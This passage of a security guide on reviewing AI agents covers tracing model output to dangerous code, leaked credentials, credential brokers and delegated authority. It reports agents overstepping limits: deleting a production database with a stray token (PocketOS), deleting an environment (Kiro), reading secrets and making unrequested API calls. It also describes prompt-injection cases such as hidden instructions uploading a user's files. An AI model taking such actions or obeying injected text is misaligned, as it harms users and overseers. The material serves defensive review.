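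*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) uses three agent tools that contain the same command-running line to show why the path from the model's input to that line matters. The first tool passes the input straight to the line. The second overwrites the input with a constant first, so the model has no influence on the command. The third compares the input with an allowlist. A text search for the line finds all three tools, but tracing the input rules out the second and shows that the reviewer needs to read the third tool's allowlist.

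For a conventional website, the sources are web forms and similar inputs. In an agent, the model's output has to be a source too. According to Xu and colleagues, two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, don't treat it as one, so they stop tracking the data at the call to the model.

Marking all model output as tainted creates the opposite problem of too many false alarms. Xu and colleagues examined 353 pairs, each consisting of a value inserted into a prompt and a sink in the same program. Human reviewers judged that in 110 of the pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could influence what reached the sink. A tool that flagged every pair would therefore raise 243 false alarms. Xu and colleagues' method first determines what the model does with the value, such as copying, summarising or ignoring it. In its best configuration, the method caught 94% of the real paths, and 73% of its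 alarms were correct.

How often the value's influence reached the sink depended heavily on the kind of output. It did so in 85% of pairs when the model turned the value into code, in 15% when the model only assigned a category, and in none of the 11 pairs where it wrote a general summary. A reviewer with little time should start with prompts that ask for code or commands. It still makes sense to write every tool as if all model output were hostile, since a call to `int` is easy to add, but that assumption is a poor way to sort hundreds of alarms.

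Untrusted text can also influence a tool call without appearing in it. For example, an email might lead an agent to delete a file that only the user had named, so searching the tool call for the email's words would find nothing. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tool that audits recordings of an agent's runs for both this kind of influence and copied text.

### What the scanners find

Static scanners read code without running it. LLMSmith, built by Liu, Deng and colleagues, looks for chains of function calls that lead from a framework's public functions to a dangerous one. TaintP2X starts with 97 known ways of calling a model and 236 sinks, and traces forwards from the model calls and backwards from the sinks. Where the traces meet, it uses a language model to discard the paths that an outsider can't influence or that a proper check already protects. Agent Audit reads configuration files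 as well as Python code.

Dynamic scanners run the program. AgentFuzz, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, writes prompts meant to steer an agent towards a particular sink and reports a flaw only if a harmless test value reaches it. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traces the code of MCP servers, then confirms each suspected flaw by triggering it through an agent. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that span several tools, such as when an agent searches for a software fix, downloads it, saves it and runs it.

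| Scanner | Tested on | Real flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith, run by AgentFuzz's developers | 20 agents | 10 | 332 |
| AgentFuzz | The same 20 agents | 34 | 0 |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 code repositories | 78 | 36 |
| *VIPER-MCP* | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 106 | 0 |
| *ChainFuzzer* | 20 agents with 998 tools | 365 | Not stated |
| *Agent Audit* | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 40 | 6 |

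The published false-positive rates for LLMSmith are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things. LLMSmith's developers reported a rate of 13.7% for the call chains the tool extracted from frameworks. In AgentFuzz's test, which counted a report as correct only if the flaw was real, 97% of LLMSmith's reports were false alarms. The two counts can differ because a call chain can exist even when no outsider controls the value at the end of it.

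Confirming each flaw by running the program removes most false alarms, but it takes longer and can miss flaws. AgentFuzz needed 69 hours of processor time for the 20 agents. Its developers inspected 83 sinks that it had not reported and found one that was vulnerable, in an agent that stored the harmful text during one exchange and ran it during the next. Flaws with several steps may be common, since 302 of ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws needed more than one tool. A reviewer who tested each tool separately would probably have missed those 302.

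Maintainers have confirmed far fewer flaws than some scanners report. Developers of the affected programs confirmed 7 of the 40 reports that He and colleagues sent them, and fixed 5. Some of the others may be real, because a developer who doesn't reply hasn't rejected the report. Cui's scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories. Of the 22 behaviours Cui reproduced in detail, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and existing safeguards protected the other 20.

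A clean report from a general-purpose scanner means little for an agent. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found that established analysers caught only 14–25% of a test set of flaws in agent software until the researchers added rules written for agents. On a test set of 42 flaws, Agent Audit did far better than Semgrep, which found 10, and Bandit, a Python scanner, which found 11. But Agent Audit's developers assembled that test set, and only 19 of the flaws involved injection or code execution. Agent Audit also can't follow a value from one function to another, so it will miss a path that runs through a helper function.

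Asking a model to read the code has also given mixed results. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), Bandit was faster and more accurate than general-purpose open-source models, whose false-positive rates ranged from 49% to 90%. That test did not cover the strongest commercial models.

### Tracing by hand

A reviewer without a specialised scanner can do much of this with a text search. In Python, useful search terms include `eval`, `exec`, `os.system`, `subprocess`, `execute`, `open`, `requests` and `yaml.unsafe_load`. The reviewer should also search for template functions and for code that inserts text into a web page. Most matches will be harmless, but they give the reviewer places to start.

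The reviewer traces the value at each sink back to its source. If the source is a constant, the reviewer can move on. If it is a file, a database or the agent's memory, the reviewer also traces what writes to it, because the model may have put the text there earlier. If the value came from the model, the reviewer notes every check between the model and the sink, and whether each one runs on the value in its final form. A check that runs before the program decodes the text or resolves the path may pass a value that differs from the one the sink receives.

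The reviewer then submits malformed but harmless output in a test copy of the system, writing the tool call by hand and giving it directly to the harness because a model might correct the value first. If a plain text field contains `2+3` and the result contains `5`, some part of the program is evaluating the text. If the surname O'Brien causes a database error, the program is probably pasting values into its queries. A word in HTML bold tags should appear on the page with the tags visible. The reviewer can also request a refund of minus five dollars, or ask for a dummy file just outside the permitted folder. In both cases, the tool should return a clear error and change nothing.

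Many repairs are as small as the one to `get_order`, but flaws that cross several functions can require much larger changes. After any repair, the reviewer should test both the malformed inputs and ordinary requests. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of automated repair agents and models on flaws from their collection. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the functional tests or only the security tests, so they either left the flaw in place or broke the feature.

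### Agents whose job is to run code

Checking output before it runs is harder for coding agents, because their purpose is to run code that a model has written. Arbitrary code is valid output, so no schema or allowlist can separate good programs from bad ones in general. For example, a command that deletes a folder may be a serious mistake or exactly what the user asked for.

Checking content still helps a little, because it can stop some recognisably dangerous commands. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker that inspects each shell command before it runs, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for unclear ones. But an agent can write a program to a file and run it with a short, innocent-looking command, and a checker that reads only the command won't detect what the program does.

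The harness can also add risk by starting programs through a shell. In the study of agent skills, 97 skills were exploitable when a live agent used them. In 95 of those cases, the agent's own shell ran the attacker's text before the skill started, and 56 of the 97 skills had no flaw of this kind in their own code. When the skill's program was started directly, without a shell, only 10 were exploitable. Harness builders can remove much of this risk by passing arguments straight to the program, although a coding agent will still need a shell for some jobs.

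Nobody can reliably approve the code in advance, so the main safeguard has to be containment. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach, and it works without judging the code's purpose. But it protects only what is outside it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that code in an isolated container can still steal the agent's key for its model provider or delete records from a database the agent is connected to. Code can also get around the restrictions. Five of AgentFuzz's 34 cases required the researchers to bypass a sandbox in the program's code runner, and they succeeded in all five.

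This overlap may partly explain why improper output handling fell to tenth in OWASP's ranking while the flaw remained serious. When an agent is supposed to run code, people may reasonably blame the damage on its excess authority rather than a missing check. The flaw also looks minor by count, since Ma and colleagues found 41 cases, or 1.4% of the vulnerabilities they reviewed. But 51.2% of those cases were critical, a larger share than among the ordinary vulnerabilities they used for comparison. A reviewer should therefore judge each unchecked sink by what it can reach. In the original `get_order`, one pasted order number goes to a database login that can read all 40,000 customer records.

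## Finding secrets and over-broad credentials within the model's reach

The shop's unchecked order number was dangerous mainly because of the login behind it, so the reviewer looks at credentials next. Three faults often occur together. A builder may put a secret, such as a password or key, in the prompt. The agent may be able to find a secret in a file or an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts). A credential may allow more than the task needs, or keep working long after the task ends. Each fault needs its own repair. For example, moving an administrator's key from the prompt to a file doesn't reduce what the key allows, and the agent can probably still read it.

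Most of these credentials are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has a copy. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving a static key can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, describes what agents get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". "Ambient" means any code running in the same place can use the secrets, and "exportable" means that code can also copy them.

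### Secrets in the prompt

Putting a key in the prompt is often the quickest way to make a tool work. Suppose the shop wants its support agent to track parcels. A developer pastes the courier's key into the system prompt (the standing instructions the harness sends with every conversation) and tells the model to include the key in its web requests.

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness usually resends the instructions, including the key, with each call. If a ticket takes eight calls, a shop that handles 200 tickets a day sends the key to the model's provider 1,600 times a day. Copies may stay in the provider's logs, the shop's own logs and any monitoring service the shop uses. If the model repeats the key in a reply, the customer gets it too. Some harnesses also save summaries of old conversations as memory, so the key could reappear weeks later in a session with someone else.

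OWASP calls this hidden context exposure, the leak of text that a builder gave the model and didn't mean others to see. Its 2025 list covered the narrower case of leaked system prompts, and advised builders to keep credentials out of the prompt and not to rely on the prompt staying secret. Telling the model never to reveal the key is weak protection. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) warn in *CapSeal* that a model can transform a credential before passing it on, so a filter that searches replies for the key is weak protection too.

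Secrets can also enter the prompt through the instruction files that coding agents load from the project they are working on. In *The New .env*, the security company Radware found keys for model providers, databases and payment services in public files of this kind. In two-thirds of the leaking repositories, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a reviewer who reads only the setup guide will miss it.

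Secrets can also reach the model through tool output, a less obvious route. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found 520 that leaked credentials, 83 on purpose and 437 through carelessness. Those 437 skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) came from programs that printed secrets, typically in debugging lines that the developer forgot to delete. Such a line does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's harness passes whatever a tool prints to the model. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and the refresh token that can obtain new ones. Deleting the line fixes the leak, but the developer must also replace any token it has already exposed.

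### Secrets in files and environment variables

Developers have long moved secrets out of source code and into environment variables or a `.env` file, which stores them as plain text. This makes sense for a conventional program, which reads only what its code specifies, but an agent with a shell can read anything its account can open. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists configuration files, login keys for other machines, information about running processes, and logs among the places where a hijacked agent could find secrets. The agent could then upload them or hide them in a public comment.

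Secrets can also leak without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 22 November that a coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, so it read out the computer's environment variables instead, including live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The story is linked to NordLayer, which sells a tool for monitoring employees' use of AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*), and relies partly on the assistant's own admission. The behaviour is still plausible, because looking through nearby settings is a normal way to deal with a missing file.

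In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding agent reported that it read a `.env` file, printed the tokens for the user's Telegram bots and used them to contact Telegram, none of which the user had requested. This is one person's account, but a small experiment by Roleke also found that agents readily pick up secrets. Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six projects and recorded everything that two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, sent to their providers. When the prompt asked for help setting up the project, both agents sent at least one secret from every project on every run. That prompt encouraged the agents to open configuration files, so other tasks may expose fewer secrets.

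An internal test at Anthropic shows that a model's own judgement may do little to protect credentials within its reach. As *How we contain Claude across products* describes, a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step asked Claude to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude's defences are designed to catch instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the theft could only have been stopped by the environment, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the file out of Claude's reach.

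### Credentials that allow too much for too long

A key's lifetime determines how long a thief can use it. If a one-year key leaks on its tenth day, it works for another 355 days, whereas a 15-minute token has usually expired before a thief finds it. But a short lifetime does little against an agent that misuses the token at once, because only a narrower scope limits what the agent can do in those 15 minutes.

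Scopes are often too coarse for this. Surapani and colleagues cite `email.send`, which doesn't restrict the recipient, the content or the task. If a provider offers no narrower scope, the builder has to enforce the remaining limits in code, as with the shop's refund cap. But often a narrower scope exists and nobody chose it, as at PocketOS.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request. The volume contained the production database, with customers' real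 bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

According to Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token was long-lived and worked for everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment within a project. A token limited to staging should have made the request fail. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

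The second fault was in Railway's API, which programs use to send it requests. Someone who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Within days, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that API deletions would have the same 48-hour delay. It also promised to rethink how it presents token scopes. The delay makes a mistaken deletion reversible, but an old account-scoped token on somebody's disk still gives access to the whole account. Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server instead, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects the user selects and leaves none on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

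Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed them too and left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website. Both accounts may be honest, since Crane could only have reported what a customer could see. But as part of its repair, Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups, which suggests that the deletion request had affected more than the display. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used to restore the data.

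Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they were written at different times. Crane's first post, on 25 April, said Railway had offered no way to get the data back. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. In between, PocketOS worked from the old copy and helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours and the recovery at two days. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, gives the early version and lists all backups as deleted.

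When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules, including one against destructive commands. This "confession", which many reports quoted, is weak evidence of the cause. A model asked about an obvious disaster is likely to give a contrite explanation whether or not it is accurate. It can reread the earlier conversation, but it has no reliable record of the computation that produced its decision. The passages that Computing quotes also don't mention the token's scope or the API's lack of a delay, only the agent's conduct. A reviewer would learn more from the harness's log, the token's settings and Railway's record of the request.

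### What scans of public files have found

Many AI tools store credentials where an agent can read them. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 tools and found that many keep credentials as plain text at predictable places in the user's home folder instead of in the operating system's encrypted keychain. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* (2025) calls MCP server configurations the new `.env` file, because they collect the secrets for every data source connected to the model. Both companies sell security products, but an academic paper, *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), similarly found that MCP servers frequently embed sensitive data in their configuration and request handling.

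Developers then publish some of these files by accident. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, according to Endor Labs, another security vendor. Across all public submissions to GitHub in 2025, GitGuardian found nearly 29 million secrets, 34% more than the year before, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of AI-assisted code submissions, against a baseline of 1.5%. This comparison does not show that the assistants caused the difference, since people who rely on them may be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects.

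The most detailed scan, by the security company Apiiro, examined public copies of a Claude Code settings file. When a user approves a command and selects "Yes, and don't ask again", the program may save the exact command in this file, along with any password in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret. More than a third of the 1,379 different secrets were for direct database access. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, although one company confirmed that its key did. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of shared code by changing a setting on the user's computer, but that setting is not included when the project is shared. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that Apiiro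 found secrets in saved conversations with agents.

An earlier scan of published software packages by a security firm found 428 copies of the same settings file, and 33 of them, about one in 13, contained live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). That is about seven times Apiiro's rate, but the sample is much smaller and comes from a different source, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the risk in any one project.

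The owner of a leaked secret should replace it first and clean up afterwards, because the secret can remain available after the file is deleted. The Hacker News reports another 734 secrets that survived only in older versions of the file, and Chen and colleagues found credentials in more than 50 independent copies of projects whose owners had already removed the credentials.

None of these scans measures how many agents use static keys and how many use short-lived tokens. They would also undercount short-lived tokens, because a 15-minute token has usually expired before anyone scans the file.

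### Moving the secret to a broker

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and makes authenticated requests on the agent's behalf. CapSeal, the prototype built by Jin and colleagues, shows how this can work. In the shop, a refund would go through these steps:

1. The harness opens a session with the broker. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be the agent.
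2. The agent asks for permission to refund up to $100 on order 5821.
3. The broker compares this with its policy and grants it, refuses it or asks a person. If it grants permission, it returns a handle, a reference that works only in this session and expires soon.
4. The agent submits the refund with the handle. The broker checks the destination, the order, the amount and how often the agent has used the handle.
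5. The broker attaches the credential and sends the request to the payment service. If the service supports it, the broker first obtains a token that lasts a few minutes and works only for this task and environment.
6. The broker removes any credentials from the response, returns the result and records the request.

The model sees the order, the amount and the result but not the payment key, so a customer's email can't make it reveal the key.

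The broker has to allow only specific requests. Jin and colleagues warn against a general proxy that attaches a key to whatever the agent sends, because the agent could still choose the destination and change the content. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a design in which the broker issues a new token for each subtask, narrower than the last, and ties it to the program meant to use it, so a thief who copies the token to another machine can't use it there.

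Some companies already keep credentials out of their agents' reach. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's startup file contained 12 keys, including keys for GitHub and Amazon's cloud, and every program on another agent's machine could read its credentials. The company's new design keeps the keys in a proxy that runs beside each agent in a separate container. Maiti also runs a security company, so the claim that this removes the whole class of problem deserves some caution. GitHub keeps the keys for model providers in one isolated proxy and those for MCP servers in another. According to *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Anthropic has made a similar change for the agents it hosts and runs the model's code in a sandbox away from the credentials.

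A broker is another service to maintain, and if the broker fails, the agent stops working. It also keeps the secrets in one place, and CapSeal's protection assumes that the attacker doesn't control the machine it runs on. Short-lived tokens can expire in the middle of a long job, so the harness needs a way to renew them. A team that can't build a broker yet can still replace an account-wide token with a narrower one, which may take only a few minutes.

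### What the agent can still do with a permitted call

A broker protects the secret, but the agent can still misuse the requests the broker allows. The broker would still send the shop's mistaken $95 refund unless it checked the price. GitHub describes how an agent without secrets could flood a project with pointless proposals, and it lets owners cap the number of proposals per run, at three for example. At PocketOS, a broker would have helped only if its policy had blocked the deletion of production volumes during a staging task. Otherwise the broker would have attached the token and sent the same request.

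The agent can also use someone else's credential. Outsiders reported a flaw to Anthropic in which a malicious file gave its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the product needs to contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. A reviewer should check that a broker rejects any credential the agent supplies, as CapSeal does.

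### Scanning, listing and planting a decoy

The reviewer first searches for secrets in everything the model can read, including the full prompt from a live session, tool descriptions, instruction files, saved memories, logs and old conversations. On the agent's machine, the reviewer runs a secret scanner under the agent's account and checks the agent's environment variables, temporary folders, command history and earlier versions of its code. Chen and colleagues found one skill that wrote a private key to a temporary folder that other users of the machine could typically read.

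Scanners recognise many keys by their standard formats, but they can miss ordinary passwords, which have no standard format. TechTalks reports that they also frequently miss credentials inside saved commands, so the reviewer should also read the agent's settings files. The results should record where each secret is and perhaps its last four characters, but not the full secret, because that would create another leak.

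Next, the reviewer adds any newly found credentials to the inventory and records the scope, owner and expiry date of each. For the shop, that part of the inventory might look like this:

| Credential | Where the agent can find it | What it allows | Owner | Expiry | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account password | Environment variable | Reading all customer records, refunding any amount | Nobody named | None | Separate, narrower logins held by a broker |
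| Courier key | Prompt | Tracking every parcel the shop sends | Support team | None | Replace it and move the new key to the broker |
| Hosting token | Old script on the server | Changing or deleting any project | A developer who left | None | Revoke it |
| Model provider key | Harness settings | Unlimited model calls | Engineering team | 11 months | Add a spending limit and move it to a proxy |

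The hosting token is the most urgent problem, although the agent has never used it and no tool refers to it. It is the same kind of credential that the PocketOS agent found. Before revoking it, the shop should check that no other program depends on it.

The last check uses a decoy, a credential that looks real but grants no access and alerts the reviewer when someone tries it. In a test copy of the system with no real secrets, the reviewer puts the decoy in a file the agent's task doesn't require. The reviewer then gives the agent that task, an ordinary one in which its own login fails. The reviewer records separately whether the agent reads the decoy, repeats it in its output or tries to use it, because each needs a different fix.

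The decoy has to be convincing. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a skilled attacker will recognise a cloud key with default settings and a generic username, and a capable model might too. Chen and colleagues gave every fake credential its own marker to trace each leak to its source. They ran each skill three times under normal conditions and three times with hostile text in its input. Without the hostile text, 237 of the 437 careless skills did not leak consistently. The traces also had to be interpreted, because 907 of the 1,427 skills that looked suspicious were harmless, in many cases because they were sending a credential to the service it was meant for.

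A few clean runs are weak evidence that an agent will leave the decoy alone. An agent that uses the decoy in one run out of ten, on average, has a 73% chance of leaving it alone three times in a row, and a 12% chance of doing so 20 times in a row. So a clean result doesn't justify leaving a real secret in the same place. After the review, the shop can keep a decoy on the live server as an alarm, since no legitimate program has a reason to use it. An alert could mean that an intruder has got in or that the agent was looking for another way to log in.

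## Checking whose authority the agent acts with, alone and through other agents

An agent can use a credential for the wrong person even when the credential is narrow, short-lived and out of the model's reach. The shop's service account can read any customer's record. The agent may properly use it to look up the customer it is answering, but giving that customer information from someone else's record would be a privacy breach. For each action, the reviewer needs to know whose rights the agent is using and whether the person who asked has those rights.

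### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A confused deputy is a program that has been led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the system folder that held both the statistics file and the billing file. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing information.

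Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Rejecting that one file name would have left the folder's other sensitive files exposed, and rejecting the whole folder would have blocked people with a good reason to write there. The compiler had two authorities, the customer's and its own, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two.

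Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler one for the debugging file, and couldn't have given it one for the billing file without having the right to use that file.

### An ordinary question, answered with the wrong rights

An agent that serves many users through one service account has the same flaw. Suppose the shop gives its employees an assistant that answers questions from company documents. Its account can open all 9,000 documents, because every department needs some of them. Leo, who packs parcels, can open only 300.

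Leo asks whether the warehouse shifts will change next year. The harness confirms that Leo is an employee and passes the question to the model, which calls a search tool. The tool logs in with the assistant's service account. The best match is a directors' memo about closing the warehouse in March, and the document service releases it because that account is allowed to read it. The model then summarizes the memo accurately for Leo.

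This happened without an attack or a mistake by the model. The harness checked that Leo was allowed to use the assistant, and the document service checked that the assistant was allowed to open the memo, but neither checked whether Leo was allowed to open it.

Surapani and colleagues describe three ways agents make the problem harder than it was for Hardy. A model chooses the action and may choose differently next time. The authority passes through several people, programs and services. The harmful request may arrive inside an email or a document, so the person who benefits may not be the one using the agent.

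The repaired `get_order` function avoids the problem by accepting only orders that belong to the customer on the ticket. Every other tool needs a similar check, and the protection fails as soon as somebody adds a tool without one.

### Three identities an agent can use

The builder can let the assistant act under its own account, under the user's full account, or with a delegated token that allows only what both the user and the task permit. Suppose that answering questions about shifts requires one folder of 12 documents, and Leo may open 10 of them. The designs then compare as follows:

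| | Agent's own account | User's full account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents within reach when Leo asks | 9,000 | 300 | 10 |
| Authority when the finance director asks about shifts | The same 9,000 documents | Everything the director can read, change or approve | Reading the shift folder |
| Cutting off one user | Remove the user from the assistant itself | Disable the user's account, which also locks the person out | Revoke the token or let it expire |
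| Name in the document service's log | The assistant | The user | The user, with the assistant acting for them |

Having the agent act under its own account is the easiest option to set up. It is also the right choice for a nightly stock count, which has no user, or for an assistant that reads only public help pages. With restricted data, it creates a risk when someone leaves, because disabling Leo's login doesn't change what the assistant can access if it never used that login.

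Running the agent as the user stops Leo from reading the memo, and many services support this without changes. But it gives the agent all of the user's rights for every task. If the agent reads a malicious document while looking up shifts for the finance director, the document's author may be able to approve payments with the director's rights, and the log would show that the director approved them.

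The delegated token is the best of the three for most work that involves private data, but it takes more effort because something has to issue the tokens and the document service has to enforce them. The available scopes may still be too coarse, and, as Surapani and colleagues note, a token can remain valid after the task ends.

A token also protects only the data the agent fetches with it. If the assistant keeps a search index or a memory built under the service account, Leo may get the memo from there.

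### Token exchange in five steps

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing their password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension for swapping one token for another. Leo's question could work like this:

1. Leo logs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies Leo, called the subject token.
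2. The harness also has an actor token, which identifies the assistant.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, the program that issues the company's tokens, and requests read access to the shift folder.
4. The server checks both tokens and whether the assistant may act for Leo. It then issues a new token for that folder, which names Leo as the subject and the assistant as the actor and expires after, say, ten minutes.
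5. The harness searches with the new token. The document service returns only what Leo may read and logs both names.

A product can support token exchange without doing all of this. The actor token is optional, according to martinuke0's blog post *RFC 8693* (2026). The standard also covers impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. Token Protocol Explorer, a teaching site, describes such a token as indistinguishable from one the user obtained directly, so the log would look as if Leo had run the search himself. The reviewer should decode a token from a test session and look for the `act` field, which records who is acting for the subject (API Evangelist, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*).

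The April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that the standards still provide no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. The agent's name may therefore drop out when a request passes from one company's system to another's. Cloud providers are working on ways to identify agents. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, previewed separate identities for individual agents in early December. A service also needs to know which person the agent is working for, which these identities don't show.

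### ServiceNow's shared secret

Letting an agent act with a user's permissions is only as safe as the check on that user's identity. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle support tickets and other internal work. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported a flaw in the channel that outside agents could use to contact a customer's ServiceNow agents.

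The channel accepted the same secret in every customer's installation. It then identified the user by email address alone, with no second login step. Anyone who had the secret and knew the email address of a customer's administrator could run that customer's agents with the administrator's rights. An example agent that came with the product could create records in any table, and Costello used it to create a new administrator account.

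The shared secret showed, at most, that a request came from some agent integration, not which customer the sender belonged to. The email address didn't prove who the sender was either, since anyone can type one. In a sound token exchange, the server would have required proof of the administrator's login before issuing a token.

On 30 October, a week after the report, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. It also removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges. That classification fits the example agent well, but an agent with fewer privileges would still have obeyed an impostor.

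### The Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AWS coding agent called Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. The newspaper also described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer.

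Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorization by default and the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

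Amazon also said it was "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS, although The Decoder quotes the company as saying only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

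The two sides mostly agree about authority. Kiro had an engineer's permissions, and they were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer's role has to cover everything the engineer may need to do in a year, while Kiro had one job. A token limited to that job might have prevented the deletion, depending on what the engineers had asked Kiro to change, which Amazon's statement does not describe.

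### Coordinators that hand over everything

In many systems, a coordinator agent plans a large job and gives each part to a sub-agent, often the same model with different instructions. The easiest way to start a sub-agent is to let it inherit the coordinator's credentials, because nobody has to work out what access each part needs and no sub-agent stops halfway with a permission error. But if five sub-agents share the coordinator's login, an attacker who fools any one of them with a malicious email can use all of that login's authority.

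Delegation Risk Framework's *Anti-patterns and Common Mistakes*, a design guide, calls the extreme case a "God Coordinator", which sees all the information, controls every component and makes every decision. The guide recommends dividing up the coordination too, so that no component has all the information. However, a coordinator with incomplete information may plan badly. Taking away credentials that the coordinator never uses has a much smaller downside.

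Surapani and colleagues describe how authority can grow as a request passes between agents. A user asks a coordinator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The coordinator passes that request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the user had authorised only reading. The sub-agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

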